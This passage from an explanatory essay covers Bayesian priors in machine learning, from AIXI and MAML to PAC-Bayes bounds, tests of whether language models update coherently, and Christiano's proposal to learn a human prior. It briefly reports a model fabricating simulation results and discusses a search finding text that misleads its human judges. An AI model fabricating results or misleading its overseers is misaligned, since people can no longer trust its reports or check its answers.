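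Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one. Another universal prior makes every policy equally good. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) adds a universal prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from acting at all. These priors are contrived, but the definition of universality doesn't exclude them. Someone still has to choose the reference machine, and nobody has found a clearly natural choice.

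Extra exploration helps an agent with a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior, the agent would draw an ordinary hypothesis about one time in eleven, depart from the policy, and discover that there was no trap. But if the trap were real, the agent would be stuck in it. Designers who add exploration therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

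### Learning a bias from other tasks

The simplest way to learn a bias without double counting is to learn it from other tasks. In the 1990s Jonathan Baxter gave a mathematical account of how this could work. A learner receives examples from several tasks drawn from the same environment, chooses a bias that suits all of them, and uses it on new tasks. Baxter's *Learning Model Bias* (posted in 2019) shows that, in suitable environments, the number of examples needed per task is at most of the order of

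a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks. Roughly, a is the cost of learning one task with a good bias, and b is the cost of finding that bias, which the tasks share.

Suppose a is 10 and b is 1,000. Learning a single task takes about 1,010 examples, but learning 100 tasks together takes 20 examples per task, and learning 1,000 takes 11. However good the bias, the number of examples per task never falls below 10. The new task's data aren't used to choose the bias, so they are counted only once. The main danger is that the new task comes from a different environment, where the learned bias may be worse than none.

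*Meta-learning* applies this idea to neural networks. In a popular method called MAML, a copy of the network trains briefly on one task. The method then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that future copies will do better on examples held out from training. After many tasks, the starting weights let the network learn similar tasks quickly.

Erin Grant and colleagues argued in 2018 that MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) amounts to estimating a hierarchical model. The starting weights are the centre of a prior over the weights each task needs, and meta-training estimates that centre from many tasks. Because this plug-in estimate ignores uncertainty about the centre, it produces false confidence when there are few tasks.

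A case with one weight shows why a starting point can act like a prior. Suppose the weight starts at 0, a single measurement with error variance 1 reads 10, and each training step moves the weight a tenth of the remaining distance to the measurement.

| Training steps | Weight | Variance of the normal prior, centred on 0, that gives the same estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
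| 100 | 10.0 | about 38,000 |

Stopping early has the same effect as a narrow prior, and continuing has the same effect as widening it. We can't tell from the weight alone whether that is the right description, because a Bayesian who kept the prior variance at 0.7 and counted the measurement about ten times would also reach 8.8.

### Distilling a Bayesian prior into a network

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to give a network a prior they had chosen. The prior came from a Bayesian model that builds definitions of formal languages (sets of strings that follow a rule) and gives shorter definitions higher probability. They drew languages from this prior and meta-trained a network on them for 25,000 rounds. The network then learned 56 test languages from small samples about as well as a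 Bayesian learner had, and far better than an ordinary network.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the meta-trained network acquired a prior. They argue that a prior should be part of what the learner optimizes, whereas meta-training only moved the network's starting point. They add that Grant and colleagues proved their result only for a simple linear case with a normal prior, and that even if it applied here, the induced prior would not be guaranteed to match the original.

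Part of this dispute is verbal, since the one-weight example shows that a starting point combined with a stopping rule can act as a prior. The experiments by Well and colleagues are stronger evidence. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network for only 6 to 15 passes through each sample. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network overfitted on all 56 languages, whereas a Bayesian learner doesn't get worse by spending longer on the same data.

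They also tested a language in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After 1,000 training strings with at most 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it failed to predict where a string should end whenever there were more than 38 a's. With 100,000 training strings, that limit rose only to 45. The Bayesian learner had found the rule itself, which works for any length.

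Well and colleagues tested one of the 40 published networks, though they don't expect the others to differ much. The network clearly acquired a useful bias towards such languages, but not the prior that McCoy and Griffiths had written down. A test on common strings could not show the difference.

### Priors in a guarantee about future errors

Engineers sometimes want a guarantee about a machine's future errors more than they want a posterior. *PAC-Bayes* theorems, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", provide one. In a common form, given n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds for every Q:

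true error of Q ≤ error of Q on the examples + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

P is a prior over possible classifiers, and Q is the distribution the machine ends up with, which needn't come from Bayes' theorem. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. The machine may use the examples in any way to choose Q, but P must not depend on them.

Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of 1,000 different pictures, and a program memorizes them. It makes no errors on these pictures but will be wrong about half the time on new ones. With a prior spread evenly over all 2^1000 ways of labelling the pictures and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the true error to 59%, which is correct but useless. If an engineer looked at the labels and chose a prior concentrated on the memorizing program, the divergence would be zero and the formula would give a limit of 6%. That limit is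 false because the labels influenced the prior.

Data splitting solves the problem here too. The engineer can use 500 pictures to choose the prior and the other 500 in the formula. A program that memorized the first 500 gets about half of the others wrong, so the limit is about 58%.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed in 2018 that an engineer can also use all the examples for both purposes if the method for choosing the prior is *differentially private*. Such a method is partly random, and replacing any one example changes the probability of each possible choice by at most a small factor. The prior can then reflect broad patterns in the data but not the details of individual examples. The guarantee is weaker because the prior depends on the data, and it weakens further as the privacy does.

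The PAC-Bayes approach resembles Darnieder's correction for a reasoner who has glanced at the data, since both let the reasoner look and then adjust for it. The PAC-Bayes approach is more practical because the engineer needs only a limit on how much any example could have affected the prior, and doesn't have to know which features of the data affected it.

### Do language models update coherently?

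Language models get their bias from training on large amounts of text. Nobody can determine a prior from their weights, so researchers test how the models' probabilities change. Several of these tests check whether the probabilities form a *martingale*, the statisticians' term for a sequence of credences that satisfies the Reflection principle and so has no predictable drift.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 the results of 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. The tosses a model generates give it no new information about the coin, so its predictions should not drift on average. Most models generally passed this test over 25 further tosses, but failures were more common over 100. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly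 failed.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning at length entrenches a model's first opinion. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and scored how strongly it supported a claim at each stage. The paper then fitted a line to predict each change of belief from the belief before it. The line's slope, called the Martingale Score, should be zero for a Bayesian. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief starting at 0.9 gains, on average, 0.05 more per step than one starting at 0.4.

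One study tested six models with three types of instructions on forecasting questions, debates from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about academic papers. When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for debates. Telling models to think critically didn't reliably help. In forecasting, larger slopes went with less accurate predictions.

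Random errors in GPT-4o's scoring are unlikely to explain these results. If it scores a belief too high at one stage, the next change will tend to look too low, which lowers the slope. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to agents that choose experiments and uses each agent's earlier beliefs to correct for such errors. A more serious limitation is that a model would get a perfect score of zero if its beliefs never changed, whatever the evidence.

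In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their own earlier answers. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Training the models further to match early answers to later ones greatly reduced the drift but didn't always improve their calibration. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian reasoning.

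A stricter test compares a model with an explicit Bayesian calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave each model a prior and all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. By the end, models that had to answer immediately gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. When models could reason first, their posteriors were almost exact, and one matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

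In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but without a way to run one, it sometimes made up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models' updates in strategic games are roughly Bayesian at first but get worse as the interaction continues.

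Training can also make quick answers more Bayesian. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. A model trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian agreed with that Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the flights users actually preferred. This is probably because users' preferences depend on facts that nobody could have inferred yet, while the Bayesian's recommendations reflect only the available evidence.

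In another test, the one most relevant to replacing a prior, Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee a loss. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, more than half of the sets were incoherent for almost every model and type of error. Within one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. A current language model can therefore be very good at updating a prior it is given, but its separate chats may not share a single prior for it to keep or replace. Filbry and colleagues recommend storing an explicit record of the model's beliefs outside the chat, which would also let people see when those beliefs had changed.

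### Whose prior should a machine have?

Even if a machine can update well from any prior, people still have to decide which prior to give it. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. "Huskies have a certain kind of face" and "huskies are dogs on snow" fit the labels equally well, so only the prior determines how the machine will classify a dog on grass. A person's prior would strongly favour the first hypothesis, but a network's might not.

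Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a remedy in his 2020 essay *Learning the prior*. Instead of letting a network generalize in its own way, we search for a text Z, possibly a very long one, that describes how the world works. People judge how plausible Z is and how well someone who believed it would have predicted the known labels. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

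log prior(Z) + log P(labels | Z)

People who have Z then answer the new questions, and a network learns to imitate them. The prior is now human, and the labels enter only through the second term. The hard part is judging Z, which might be too long for anyone to read. People would need AI systems to help assess it, and a powerful search might find a text that seems plausible only because it misleads them.

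In a companion essay, *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano argues that the wrong prior is dangerous as well as inefficient. A network's bias may do little harm to a system with a simple goal whose success is easy to measure, but much more to a system meant to answer questions that people can't check, because nothing corrects its bad generalizations. Systems that pursue simple goals could then outperform the ones people want. This argument is speculative, but the husky example shows why good results on checkable questions are weak evidence about answers people can't check.

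In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an imaginary critic argues that we should give an updateless AI exactly our own prior. The critic says an AI with a broader prior would sacrifice things we value for the sake of worlds we don't believe in, and one with a better-informed prior might refuse bargains that we would endorse. But we don't know exactly what our prior is, so Demski wants the AI to find out which of two candidates is the human one.

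The AI would have to be careful about what it counts as evidence of which prior is ours. Suppose one candidate prior gives a pump a 0.5 probability of being faulty, the other gives it 0.1, and the AI considers the two candidates equally likely to be ours. If it treats them like two possible fault rates in a hierarchical model, seeing the warning light raises its credence in the first candidate to 0.66, because the light is more probable under that candidate. But the light is evidence about the pump, and by itself is not evidence of what people believe. The AI should keep the candidates at even odds, note that the human posterior is either 0.80 or 0.31, and study people to find out which.

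Studying people might not settle the matter either, because they may not endorse the prior they have. If people give the pump a prior of 0.1 only because they misread a table of fault rates, an AI that copied their credences would copy the mistake. An AI that tried to learn which prior they endorse would instead show them the table again.
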